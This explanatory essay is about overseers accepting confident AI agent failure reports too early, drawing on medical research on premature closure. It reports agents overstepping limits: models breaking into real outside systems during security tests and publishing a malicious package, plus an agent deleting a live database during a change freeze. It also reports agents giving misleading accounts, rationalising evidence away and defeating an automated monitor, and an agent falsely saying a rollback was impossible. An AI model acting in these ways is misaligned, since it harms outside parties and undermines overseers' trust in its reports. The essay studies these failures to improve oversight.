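# How confident reports from AI agents end the human search for the cause of a failure

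## An agent's account of a failure, accepted in July 2026 and withdrawn in September

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, with little human direction. Companies use agents to write software, run online services and test computer security. The overseer is the person who must decide whether to accept an agent's work or its account of a failure. An overseer seldom watches every step and relies on a report, the agent's own account of what it did, what it found and what caused any failure. The transcript is the full record of the agent's actions, the results its tools returned and the reasoning it wrote down. A transcript can contain more than 2,000 actions and a report only a few lines, so an overseer with little time may read only the report. People outside the company usually cannot see the transcript. *Incident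 Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that public accounts of incidents leave out sensitive material, such as an agent's reasoning and browser history, which could help investigators find the cause.

When an AI agent explains its own failure by confidently naming a cause, the overseer may stop looking while the real cause is still present. Doctors make a similar mistake, called premature closure, when they settle on a first diagnosis and stop considering reasonable alternatives. Stopping can also be the right decision, since every check takes time and is worthwhile only if reports are wrong often enough. In the summer of 2026 the AI company Anthropic accepted its models' account of a serious failure, but kept investigating and withdrew the explanation six weeks later.

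### Three break-ins and a first explanation

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began searching 141,006 of its own test runs for anything similar. Within a day it had found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into outside organizations' systems. It published its account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), on 30 July.

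All three incidents happened during capture-the-flag tests, in which a model has to break into a machine on a closed network and retrieve hidden text. Each model's prompt said it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the tests. Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company, found a real one with nearly the same name, and took data from it. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. An internal research model broke into a company's web application, then recognized that the company was real and stopped.

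Anthropic based its explanation of this behavior on the reasoning in the transcripts, where the models often described the real internet as part of the exercise. The company concluded that the models had believed this, "arguably reasonably", given what the prompt had told them. It judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model through a test, and an alignment failure is a fault in the model's own conduct, measured against what its developers want. The remedies Anthropic announced mostly fitted this judgment. It promised better isolation of test environments, closer monitoring and clearer prompts, but also more training on how far a model should go to complete a task.

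Some of the evidence in the July account fitted the explanation poorly. Opus 4.7 recognized in all four of its runs that it had reached a real system, and it carried on. Mythos 5 wrote early in its run that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then reasoned its way back to the view that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026. It needed an email account to register with PyPI and a phone number to open the account, so it tried to obtain money for the number. Anthropic reported all of this and remarked that a human participant would probably have realized by then that the exercise had become real, but it did not change its general explanation.

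### What further investigation changed

By 31 August Anthropic had partly changed its explanation. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) kept the operational failure as a cause but added two faults in the models. One was motivated reasoning, meaning that the models may have interpreted new evidence in ways that let them keep their first belief. The other was a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Anthropic still blamed the test setup in part, and it listed what it did not yet know, including whether the models had knowingly disregarded signs that the systems were real.

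Anthropic withdrew the account on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now thought that Claude, in its reasoning, had leaned toward the view that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence against this.

The researchers first went through the reasoning in the Mythos 5 transcript action by action. They found that the model had described what it saw as part of the simulation 72% of the time and had not addressed whether it was real 27% of the time. It clearly labeled something as a sign of the real internet in only three places, about 1% of actions. The researchers then gave fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same tool results one at a time, without the history of the task, and the copies judged 79% of them to come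 from real systems. The comparison is a little uneven, because the copies had to answer the question and the working model could ignore it. Even so, Anthropic could infer that the model could recognize the evidence and that something during the task had kept it from doing so. The July reading of the transcript could hardly have revealed this, since a model can write the same sentences whether its mistake is honest or biased.

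The researchers also cut the transcript off at many points and questioned the model from there. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to uploading the package, it acknowledged a possible effect on real systems in about 88% of its answers. That figure had fallen to about 15% by action 250 of roughly 1,880, and was near zero when the model published the package. When the model admitted some risk, the researchers asked why it was going ahead. In 56% of these cases it took the admission back, and in 7% it stopped or reduced what it was doing. In one exchange it first put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When challenged, it called that number a lazy hedge and lowered it to between 1 and 2%, though nothing about the target had changed. An overseer who received only one of these figures could not have known how little basis it had.

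Anthropic tested the July explanation more directly by restarting Mythos 5 from chosen points in the transcript with altered tool results. If the model attacked because it believed the target was simulated, evidence that the target was real should have reduced the attacks. In reruns that started as the model was about to settle on the malicious package, signs of a real network raised the share in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it went on to act outside its test environment stayed near 45%, which suggests that the belief was not the main cause.

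The reruns partly supported the July reading. When a tool result stated outright that the host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so. Strong evidence short of certainty was not enough to stop it. Anthropic acknowledged weaknesses in the reruns. An edited transcript never quite reproduces the original situation, and a model restarted mid-attack may continue partly because the attack is already under way.

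Last, the researchers used tools that translate the model's internal activity into words. Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated at 234 actions, and at 44 of them (19%), the translation contained a signal that the environment was real. Anthropic treated this as only a weak hint that the model's statements were more confident than its internal state, because such tools can produce plausible descriptions of things that are not there.

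The same methods sometimes supported an agent's account. Opus 4.7 had stated that its target was a real company and had assumed that it had permission to attack it. When the researchers added further proof that the company was real, the model acted against the target about as often as before. When they added a banner stating that access was not permitted, the rate fell from about 69% to about 23%, and an explicit note from the operator brought it to zero. Opus 4.7 was wrong about having permission and had not checked, but it does seem to have acted on that belief. In July Anthropic had found it encouraging that its most recent model, the internal research model, stopped when it recognized a real company. But when restarted from that same moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns.

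Continuing the search also revealed causes that better network settings would not have fixed. Anthropic found that it had trained the final version of Mythos 5 without certain exercises designed to teach a model to accept failure when it meets a legitimate obstacle. It now considers this omission a mistake that probably contributed to the model's conduct. Anthropic also found a fourth incident, which the July search had missed because that search, too, had relied on an AI agent to select the transcripts.

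Mythos 5's reasoning could mislead software as well as people. When Anthropic ran an automated monitor over the transcript, it flagged about 1% of the model's actions when the reasoning was included and about 50% when it was left out.

A second organization reached similar results on a different incident. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, had been testing Mythos 5 when the model tried to slip malicious code into a software project belonging to a real person. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran that episode with up to 16 added pieces of information suggesting or stating that this person was real and had nothing to do with the test. The more they added, the more often the model answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. It still attacked in every rerun they observed. Five of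 the six other models they tested, two of them from OpenAI, also frequently attacked after giving such answers, although for some the gap between their answers and their actions depended on how the researchers worded the question.

Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the quality of the model's arguments. Mythos 5 had found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project and inferred that the project's owner must be an AI. A human programmer who uses such an assistant would leave the same file, so it is not diagnostic evidence, which would look different if the proposed explanation were wrong. The researchers listed 15 clearly invalid arguments of this sort and searched the models' answers for them. Every one they found favored the conclusion that the owner was simulated.

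### How much the models' words explain

Blaming the July error on the models' words alone would be unfair. Anthropic had presented the July account as its current understanding, had promised updates, and was already talking to METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, about an outside review. In September it described the earlier analysis as preliminary and said that its wish to disclose the incidents quickly had been a constraint. That wish was reasonable, because the two organizations it had managed to reach by the end of July had not noticed the break-ins themselves. The Decoder reported that METR expects a full investigation of an agent's misbehavior to take weeks or months, and sees a use for narrower early investigations that give the public the basic facts.

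Past experience also favored an innocent explanation. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on how to investigate alarming behavior in AI models, observes that closer study of such behavior has mostly found benign causes. The investigators had also already found one real cause. Someone had left the internet connection open, and Anthropic still holds that the incidents would not have happened otherwise. Once people have found one true cause, a second is easy to overlook, especially when the first is a configuration problem and the second is a fault in the company's own product.

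Nobody knows how much each of these influences contributed, because no second team investigated the incidents without seeing the models' reasoning. Anthropic did list its reliance on that reasoning among the errors. The case is also more troubling than the everyday one, because the explanation Anthropic accepted came from the transcripts, which are the record a suspicious overseer would check. A transcript contains the agent's interpretation of events throughout, alongside its actions and the tool results, so a person who reads all of it can still accept the agent's version.

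### The Replit database

A year earlier, a much simpler check had exposed a false report. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with an agent from the coding platform Replit. During a freeze that forbade any changes, the agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent admitted to running unauthorized commands and called the episode "a catastrophic failure on my part". The agent also told Lemkin that he could not recover the data with a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier state. AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), a copy of an article from The Register, quotes Lemkin's post about the recovery. The agent had told him it had destroyed every version of the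 database, but he found that "the rollback did work".

The details come mainly from Lemkin's own posts, and he could not tell whether the agent had invented its answer or did not know about the recovery function. The agent made the false statement alongside a frank and accurate confession, which may have made it easier to believe. Lemkin only had to try the rollback to test the statement, and he would have lost the data if he had believed it. He later told Fortune that he would have challenged the agent if he had known then what he had since learned about such tools.

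### A payment service at night

Most failures that reach an overseer are less dramatic than these. In an invented example, a company's payment service begins to time out at 2:10 a.m. The agent on duty reads the logs, sees that the service has used all 100 of its allowed database connections, and raises the limit to 200. The timeouts stop. At 8 a.m. the engineer in charge finds a report in which the agent states, without hedging, that the connection limit was too low, that it has raised the limit, and that nobody needs to do anything more.

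The agent was wrong about the cause. The day before, the company had released a new version of the service with a retry loop, code that keeps resending a request when the answer is slow. During the night, the database slowed for a few minutes. The loop sent dozens of requests for each waiting payment, and these filled every connection. The higher connection limit made room for the extra requests, and the database soon returned to its normal speed.

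The timeouts would also have stopped if the limit had been the cause, so the recovery doesn't show which explanation is right. The engineer could tell from two other facts, which would take about fifteen minutes to look up. The old limit had carried heavier daytime traffic for months, and although the number of payments that night was normal, the number of requests per payment was many times higher than in the week before. Neither fact is in the report, and the loop is still in the released code.

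## Premature closure: ending a diagnosis too early

The engineer who opens the agent's report at 8 a.m. is like a hospital doctor taking over from the night shift. A colleague has already made a diagnosis and started treatment, the patient seems better, and the doctor has to decide whether to keep looking. Researchers have studied this decision in medicine for decades and have names for the ways it goes wrong.

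### How doctors reach a diagnosis

The US National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015) describes diagnosis as a cycle. A doctor gathers information by talking to the patient, examining them, ordering tests and consulting colleagues, then interprets it and gathers more. Early on, the doctor usually has a differential diagnosis, a list of possible causes. The most likely one may become the working diagnosis. The Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine explains that a working diagnosis is likely but unconfirmed, and other diseases remain possible.

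New findings shorten the list. When only one or two candidates remain, the doctor verifies the leading one by checking whether it explains the symptoms, fits the patient's history and risk factors, and is enough on its own to account for everything.

The doctor also has to decide when to stop investigating. According to the National Academies, the aim is to reduce uncertainty enough to make good decisions about care, and treatment can begin while doubt remains. The patient's response then helps test the diagnosis. If a drug that normally works for the diagnosed disease doesn't help, the diagnosis may be wrong. Improvement is weaker evidence that the diagnosis is right, because the same drug may help with several diseases and some patients would have recovered anyway.

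The agent in the payment example skipped most of this. It considered only one cause, the connection limit, and tested it only by applying the fix. A fuller list would have included a rush of customers and a fault in the new release, and the fifteen minutes of looking up figures would have told the three apart.

### A study of 100 diagnostic errors

In *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (2005), Graber, Franklin and Gordon defined premature closure as failing to keep considering reasonable alternatives after a first diagnosis. They gathered 100 cases of diagnostic error by internists, doctors who treat adults for internal diseases. The cases came from autopsies that contradicted the diagnosis, hospitals' quality reviews and voluntary reports. The National Academies explain that a case counted as an error if the diagnosis was wrong, missed or needlessly late, "as judged from the eventual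 appreciation of more definitive information". Ninety of the cases involved injury, including 33 deaths.

For each case, the researchers read the records, interviewed the people involved where they could, and listed everything that had contributed to the error. In seven cases they found nobody and nothing to blame. In the other 93 they identified 548 factors, or 5.9 per case. System factors, such as inefficient procedures and poor communication, contributed in 65% of cases. Cognitive factors, meaning faults in a doctor's perception or reasoning, contributed in 74%. These figures imply that 46 of the 100 cases had both.

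The most common cognitive problems involved faulty synthesis, or putting the available information together wrongly. Premature closure was the most common cause. Lack of knowledge was uncommon, though researchers still dispute how much it matters.

The average case had almost six contributing factors, so premature closure was usually one of several. The study doesn't show that a doctor who had kept looking would have found the right diagnosis. A lost test result or a missing interpreter could have made a longer search fail too.

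### A patient with "heart failure"

*An elderly woman with 'heart failure'* (Mull, Reilly and Myers, 2015) describes a case that combined several of these faults. A Spanish-speaking woman with diabetes, high blood pressure and rheumatoid arthritis came to an emergency department with a cough and worsening shortness of breath. She had also been losing weight. Her son translated, but he did not know all her medications, and most of her records were at another institution. A blood marker of heart strain was high, and a trainee radiologist thought the chest X-ray showed congestion. The emergency doctor ordered a drug that removes excess fluid and handed her over as a patient with heart failure.

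The night doctor had six other admissions and wrote down heart failure without listing any alternative. The patient did not improve over the next two days. On the third day, two junior doctors who had noticed faint patches in the final X-ray report suggested a lung disease. The senior physician dismissed the idea, and they did not raise it again.

On the fourth day, her medication lists arrived and showed that she had been taking infliximab, which suppresses the immune system. A heart scan from the first day, which had been lost in a queue, turned out to be normal. A more detailed scan of her chest showed innumerable tiny nodules, and a culture later pointed to tuberculosis. She died about two weeks after starting tuberculosis treatment.

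Mull and colleagues find seven cognitive biases in this case and write that each can lead to premature closure. This is a helpful way to arrange the terms, because premature closure is the end of the search and most of the neighboring concepts are possible causes of it.

### Anchoring, confirmation bias and other neighbors

Anchoring means giving a first impression too much weight when later evidence arrives. The senior physician anchored on heart failure when the junior doctors brought up the X-ray report. In the payment example, an engineer would be anchoring if they looked up the requests per payment, saw that the number was many times higher than usual, and concluded that the service needed the higher limit even more than the agent thought. This engineer kept searching and found the decisive fact, but fitted it to the agent's explanation. An engineer who closes the ticket without opening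 the figures has committed premature closure and has no later evidence to misjudge.

Confirmation bias affects which evidence a person looks for and how they read it. UCSF's *The Role of Clinical Reasoning in Diagnostic Excellence*, a 2025 primer on diagnostic error, describes it as a tendency to focus on evidence for a working hypothesis instead of seeking evidence that would refute it. The hospital team emphasized the blood marker and the X-ray over the weight loss. An engineer with the same bias might confirm that the service was using all 100 connections at 2:10 a.m. and that the timeouts ended after the agent raised the limit. Both are true, but both would also be true if the retry loop were to blame, so even an hour of such checks might not help the engineer tell the two explanations apart.

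Radiologists use the term satisfaction of search for missing a second abnormality after finding a first. A radiologist might notice a broken rib and overlook a tumor in the same image. The first finding is correct, so checking it again would not reveal the tumor. In the payment example, an engineer could find the retry loop, remove it and never ask why the database had slowed down. Anthropic's July account is similar, with the open internet connection as the correct first finding.

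Diagnostic momentum usually involves more than one person. A tentative diagnosis becomes accepted as it passes from one person to the next, although nobody has added evidence. "Heart failure" passed this way from the emergency doctor to the night doctor to the day team. In the payment example, the engineer might copy the agent's explanation into the incident log. A colleague preparing the monthly summary then counts the incident as a capacity problem, and a manager who reads the summary orders a larger database, which is the most expensive decision of the three and the one made with the least evidence. The agent's report makes this more likely because the agent stated its explanation without hedging, so the engineer had no sign that it was only a working diagnosis.

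When the first diagnosis comes from a machine, a person may also rely on it instead of searching for the cause themselves. Researchers call this automation bias and study it separately from premature closure.

Medical writers do not use "premature closure" and "anchoring" consistently. AHRQ PSNet's *Diagnostic Errors* (2019), a primer from a US government patient-safety site, gives premature closure as another name for anchoring. In its example, doctors dismissed a patient's repeated positive blood tests for a bacterium as contamination, but the patient had a heart infection. UCSF's primer defines the two terms separately in its text but combines them in its table. One study's count of premature closure may therefore include cases that would be counted as anchoring in another, so the figures may not be comparable.

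The difference still matters in practice, because an engineer who never opened the request figures needs a reason to open them, while one who misread them needs to ask what they would look like if the agent were wrong.

### Three hard cases

*Avoiding Cognitive Errors in Clinical Decision Making* (2020) defines premature closure as ending the diagnostic process "before all relevant information is obtained". Read literally, this would make almost every diagnosis premature, since doctors rarely have all the relevant information when they act. Graber's definition is more workable because it depends only on whether the person considered reasonable alternatives. Three variations on the payment example show what counts as premature closure under his definition.

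In one variation, the engineer checks the agent's explanation properly and is still wrong. The number of requests per payment is normal, there has been no new release, and the service has come close to its connection limit on several recent days, so the engineer accepts the report. Two weeks later, a supplier announces a hardware fault that holds connections open and does not show up in the logs. The diagnosis was wrong, but the engineer did not stop too early. Graber and colleagues would call this a no-fault error, the type that accounted for seven of their 100 cases. A manager who reprimands the engineer will encourage the whole team to spend days on incidents that need only fifteen minutes.

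An engineer can close a diagnosis too early and still be right. Suppose the company has grown and 100 connections really are too few. The engineer reads the first line of the report and closes the ticket a minute later. The cause is correct and the repair works, so nobody will record the case as an error. By Graber's definition it is still premature closure, because the engineer considered no alternatives. The good result may even strengthen the habit. If nine in ten of an agent's reports are right, accepting all of them without reading further will usually work. This could be a sensible policy if the engineer knew the agent's record and knew that a mistake would do little harm, but an engineer who knows neither has been lucky.

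The third variation is a long search that never included the right cause. The engineer considers the connection limit, a rush of customers, a slow query and an outside attack. After an hour of testing, the engineer has ruled out everything but the limit, without ever considering the retry loop. This is common in medicine. Mull and colleagues cite a study of emergency patients with vague symptoms, in which the true diagnosis was among the physician's first three candidates 29% to 83% of the time.

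Whether the third case is premature closure depends on why the retry loop was missing from the engineer's list. If the engineer knew about the new release and did not think of it, the list was too short, and the definition fits. If nobody had told the engineer about the release, the main fault lies in the company's communication, as in the case of the woman whose medication lists reached her doctors four days late. If the engineer had never heard of retry loops, the problem was a lack of knowledge. In all three situations, more testing of the same four candidates would have been useless. The engineer needed a new candidate, probably from a colleague or from a record they had not yet opened.

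### What makes a search feel finished

People often stop well before they run out of ideas. *Learning to reason* (Perkins, 2019) reports twelve experiments on how people reason about social and political questions. Participants wrote down their thoughts on an issue, and the researchers scored the arguments. Participants most neglected the case against their own position. In some of the experiments, the researchers then prompted them to develop their arguments further, without suggesting any content, and they could add far more than they had offered at first. More intelligent participants reasoned in a somewhat more one-sided way.

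*Two Empirical Approaches to the Study of Reasoning* (Finocchiaro, 1994) describes an earlier interview study by the same psychologist. Each of the 320 participants gave reasons for their views on two of four questions, such as whether a five-cent deposit on bottles would reduce litter. The researchers sorted by type about 2,000 objections to these arguments, some of them raised by the participants themselves. Most did not concern errors of logic. By far the most common was that another line of argument from the same starting point could lead to the opposite conclusion. Another common objection was that something else could have caused the effect. For example, a participant might blame television for rising violence when lax courts could also explain it. The same objection applies to the engineer who credits the higher connection limit with ending the timeouts.

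The experiments show that people stop early, when they could have gone on. Perkins interpreted this to mean that people stop when their account makes sense to them. The experiments also concerned matters of opinion, on which participants could not run a test and lost nothing by being wrong. An engineer can look up the request figures and has more reason to do so.

Explaining something also makes people believe it more. Hirt and Markman describe a typical experiment in which researchers ask one group to imagine or explain how a future event might come about and give another group no such task. The first group then rates the event as more likely. Koehler (1991) reviewed such studies in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* and found the same pattern.

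Koehler also proposed a reason for it. To explain a hypothesis, people have to assume temporarily that it is true and see how well it accounts for the evidence. This leads them to frame the problem in terms of the hypothesis, interpret the evidence as if the hypothesis were true, and look for information relevant to it. They don't consider the alternatives in the same way, so they become more confident in the hypothesis and less confident in the alternatives.

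An engineer who reads the agent's report may go through something similar. To follow it, they have to picture the service filling its 100 connections, new requests waiting for a free one, and the waiting requests timing out. Each step makes sense, which makes the explanation seem better. The engineer has not pictured how a retry loop would fill the same connections, so they can't compare the two explanations fairly. In the typical experiment, people produced an explanation themselves, and reading someone else's may have a weaker effect. But Koehler's argument does cover reading, because it holds that any task in which a person treats a hypothesis as true is enough to produce the effect. The simplicity of the agent's explanation, "the limit was too low", may also matter, since Tešić and Hahn note that people are more likely to believe simple explanations.

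*The seductions of clarity*, by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, distinguishes understanding something from the sense of clarity that usually comes with it. Nguyen argues that people do not have time to pursue every question to the end, so they take confusion as a signal to continue and clarity as a signal that they have thought enough. This shortcut is reasonable, but it fails when something produces the feeling without the understanding. Nguyen is mainly concerned with people who do this on purpose, such as those who promote conspiracy theories. He adds that it can also happen without bad intent, just as an excellent pastry shop can work against a customer's diet. Similarly, an agent that writes short, orderly reports because customers like them could lead overseers to stop investigating early.

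Nguyen argues for the idea using findings from psychology and sociology, but says the argument can only make it a plausible hypothesis. Some medical evidence is consistent with it. Mull and colleagues cite a study in which physicians' confidence stayed high however difficult the case was, and was a poor guide to whether they were right. If doctors stop when they feel sure, they will stop at about the same point in hard cases as in easy ones.

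Accident investigators face this problem more acutely, because a chain of causes has no natural end. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen argued in 1990 that investigators work backward from the damage and tend to stop at a familiar event with a known remedy. Hollnagel, in *The Need to Understand Why Things Go Wrong*, adds an argument from Nietzsche that an unexplained event is uncomfortable and a familiar explanation brings relief. Neither argument rests on an experiment, but both closely fit the payment example. Engineers often see full connection pools, and the remedy is to change one number. The agent reported that this was the cause and that the remedy was already in place, which left the engineer with no obvious reason to keep looking.

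The experiments support two modest claims, that people stop while they still have more to say and that explaining a possibility makes it seem more likely. The ideas about clarity and familiar causes are plausible extensions of these claims. No participant in these studies was reading an AI agent's account of a failure.

### The hindsight objection

Much of the medical evidence has a serious weakness. Graber and colleagues chose cases in which the diagnosis was wrong, and they knew it was wrong when they looked for causes. Doctors who made correct diagnoses may have stopped just as early. Without those cases for comparison, the study cannot show how much premature closure raises the risk of error. AHRQ PSNet puts typical estimates of the diagnostic error rate at 10% to 15%, so studying only errors leaves out the large majority of diagnoses.

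Safety researchers have raised the same problem outside medicine. *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents* (Dekker, 2002) warns that investigators easily become "retrospective outsiders". They look back on a sequence of events that seems to lead inevitably to the accident and point out where people went wrong. This explains little, because the people involved did not know how the sequence would end.

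*Is bias in the eye of the beholder?* (Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues, 2017) tested how much knowing the outcome affects reviewers. Thirty-seven physicians read eight accounts of a diagnosis and chose from a list the cognitive biases they saw in each. The outcome implied that the diagnosis was correct in half of the accounts and wrong in the other half. The physicians reported an average of 1.75 biases when the diagnosis seemed correct and 3.45 when it seemed wrong. They reported individual biases 73% to 125% more often in the accounts where the diagnosis seemed wrong.

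The doctors also disagreed about which biases were present. Their agreement on individual biases scored between 0.000 and 0.044, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Zwaan and colleagues had recruited them from the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine, whose members have a particular interest in diagnostic error.

This result should lower confidence in any ranking of biases, including the finding that premature closure is the most common. It should also lower confidence in Mull and colleagues' seven biases, since they chose their case for its bad outcome. The physicians in the experiment had less to work with than Graber's team, which had medical records and some interviews rather than short, deliberately ambiguous accounts. But reviewers with more information still know that the patient died.

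Reviewers can still find evidence of premature closure despite this objection. They can disagree about whether the senior physician's mistake was anchoring or overconfidence and still agree that the team had listed no alternative to heart failure, since the notes show this and were written before anyone knew the outcome. In the payment example, a reviewer can establish whether the engineer opened the request figures before closing the ticket and how long opening them would have taken. It is harder to judge fairly whether an alternative was reasonable. Hiding the outcome from the reviewers and including cases that ended well can help.

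Experiments can avoid the problem because researchers choose the participants and tasks before anything has gone wrong. The studies by Perkins and those that Koehler reviewed were done this way, and the method also works in medicine. Staal, Alsma and colleagues tried to induce a bias in 117 trainee doctors by first showing them certain cases and then asking them to diagnose others that looked similar but had a different cause. With this design, researchers know in advance which wrong answer the bias should produce, and they count correct answers as well as errors. They can also find that the bias has no effect, which they could not learn from a collection of errors.

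Hindsight also affects the story of Anthropic's July account. A reader who knows that the company withdrew its explanation will easily spot the passages that fitted it badly. But Anthropic itself expressed some doubt in July, before it knew it would withdraw the explanation, and the results of its later reruns do not depend on hindsight either.

A company that reviews only the incidents in which an agent's explanation was wrong will find many hasty decisions by engineers, but it won't know how many equally hasty decisions did no harm. To find out, it would have to take a random sample of all the reports its engineers accepted and look for the true cause of each failure.

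## How often agent reports are right, and when another check pays

The company could learn how often its agent is right by checking a random sample of accepted reports. The engineer who reads the payment report at 8 a.m. needs that figure too, because it largely determines whether investigating the night's timeouts again is worth the time. That decision also depends on how good the check is and how much harm a mistake would do.

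### A rule for when to stop

Let p be the chance that the report is right and L the loss from accepting it if it is wrong. Let d be the chance that a check exposes a wrong report, and c the cost of the check. A check saves something only if the report is wrong and the check exposes the mistake, so its expected saving is (1 − p) × d × L. The engineer should check again while

(1 − p) × d × L > c

and stop once the saving no longer exceeds the cost.

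An engineer could use the agent's stated confidence as p if the agent were well calibrated, meaning, for example, that it was right in nine out of ten cases where it said it was 90% confident. The agent in the payment example gave no number and didn't hedge, so an engineer might assume its confidence was close to 100%. Under the rule, 100% confidence never justifies a check, however large the loss, so an engineer who trusts an overconfident agent will stop investigating at once.

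Suppose that accepting a wrong explanation of the timeouts leads to 40 hours of work on a second outage, repairs and a larger database that nobody needed. Suppose also that a check takes one hour and exposes half of all wrong reports. The check takes longer than the fifteen minutes needed to look up the request figures because the engineer doesn't know beforehand which figures to look up.

If 95% of the agent's reports are right, the expected saving is 0.05 × 0.5 × 40 = 1 hour. The check takes as long as it saves, so the engineer may as well accept the report. If only 60% are right, the expected saving is 0.4 × 0.5 × 40 = 8 hours, and the check is worth doing.

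A check that finds nothing wrong gives the engineer more reason to trust the report. Out of 100 reports at the 60% level, 60 are right and 40 are wrong. The check catches half of the wrong ones, so 80 reports pass, and 60 of them (75%) are right. Each further check halves the number of wrong reports that remain, so the next one is worth less.

| Check | Chance the report is right before the check | Expected saving | Cost |
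|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 8 hours | 1 hour |
| Second | 75% | 5 hours | 1 hour |
| Third | 86% | 2.9 hours | 1 hour |
| Fourth | 92% | 1.5 hours | 1 hour |
| Fifth | 96% | 0.8 hours | 1 hour |

The engineer should stop after four clean checks, even though one in 25 of the reports accepted at that point will still be wrong, because a fifth check would take more time than it saves. Accepting every report without checking would lead to an expected loss of 16 hours per report. With up to four checks, the expected loss falls to about 4 hours, including the time spent checking.

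The calculation assumes that a right report always passes the check, but real checks raise false alarms. If this one wrongly flagged one in ten right reports, and each false alarm wasted three hours, a check that broke even when 95% of reports were right would instead lose about 17 minutes per report on average.

It also assumes that checks fail independently, so that the second check is as likely to catch a mistake the first one missed as it is to catch any other. This is plausible if the engineer looks at the traffic, then at the list of recent releases, and then asks a colleague who knows the database, but much less plausible if the engineer searches the same log four times.

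Because the rule accounts for only the next check, an engineer who follows it can stop too soon when two checks are useful only together. For example, the number of requests per payment during the failure is of little use without the number from the week before.

### When the same agent does the checking

Having the agent check its own report takes the engineer almost no time, but the agent may overlook the same mistake every time. In an extreme case, it finds half of its mistakes on the first check and never finds the rest. Of the 40 wrong reports in 100, the first self-check then exposes 20 and the next three expose none. A report that passes all four checks has a 75% chance of being right, but an engineer who assumed that the checks were independent would put it at 96%. The engineer would therefore expect to lose 1.6 hours by accepting the report, when the expected loss is 10 hours. A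 different kind of check that exposes half of the remaining mistakes would still save 5 hours on average, however often the agent had approved its own work.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models judge work by copies of themselves. The 100 programming tasks required changing about 107 lines of code across four files on average. After a model attempted a task, a fresh copy read the result and estimated the chance that the solution was correct. The copy could explore the code but not run tests. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded at 22% of the tasks, while its copies estimated 77% on average. The corresponding figures were 35% and 73% for GPT-5.2-Codex, and 27% and 61% for Claude Opus 4.5.

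An overseer who knows about this overconfidence can correct for it. In the payment example, an engineer who believed a 77% estimate would stop after three clean checks, while one who knew the true rate was 22% would be prepared to make seven.

A correction can't help if the agent is equally confident about its successes and its failures. Gemini succeeded on 22% of its tasks, so an agent that answered 22% every time would have been perfectly calibrated on them but useless for choosing which results to check. Researchers call the ability to tell successes from failures discrimination. On the scale that Kaddour and colleagues used, guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The three models scored between 0.51 and 0.58 when they reviewed finished work. They tended to do slightly better when they estimated how likely success was before anyone had attempted the task, but the differences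 could be due to chance.

The researchers also told the copies to look for bugs before giving an estimate, which made all three models less confident. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by 11 points for correct results and 12 points for incorrect ones, so the estimates separated the two about as well as before. The other two models lowered their estimates more for incorrect results, though with only 100 tasks this too could be chance.

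Using a different company's model doesn't guarantee an independent check either. When the models predicted success or failure in advance, all three agreed on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. Newer models can do more than these three, so the gap between 22% and 77% may be out of date, though a higher success rate doesn't by itself make a model better at telling its successes from its failures.

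Copies of a model may make the same mistakes partly because they have the same expectations. Eddie Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, gave four agents identical data under different labels. In one task, the agents had to decide from 20,000 synthetic health records whether an exposure, labeled as a COVID-19 vaccine, alcohol or X, caused throat cancer. Across 1,800 runs in medicine, elections and geopolitics, the agents most often confirmed a hypothesis when they had already considered it likely. An agent that expects timeouts to come from too few connections may interpret the logs that way each time it reads them.

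However, repeated runs can differ. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) had agents carry out tasks in astrophysics and genomics, running each configuration of the agent five times. In 42% of configurations, the agent finished in some runs and not in others. This suggests that some mistakes happen by chance and that another run could avoid them. Asking the agents to verify their answers had little effect on how they did so, but giving them a dedicated verification tool changed their verification substantially. A request to double-check may therefore take little effort but have a d close to zero.

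### False accounts of the work

An agent can be wrong about the cause of a failure and still be honest about its work. The agent in the payment example did read the logs and raise the limit, as it reported. If it had also claimed to have compared the night's traffic with the previous week's, that claim would have been false. An overseer can catch a false claim like this by looking for the action in the transcript. This check may miss a wrong diagnosis, because the agent can carry out every step it describes and still draw the wrong conclusion.

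Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured false accounts with a test called OverclaimBench. They gave agents five review tasks, including a security audit of a billing service and a review of mathematical proofs. All the files in a task could fit in every model's memory at once. They tested twelve models in 1,140 runs and compared each final report with the transcript. They counted a file as read if the agent had seen at least one line found only in that file.

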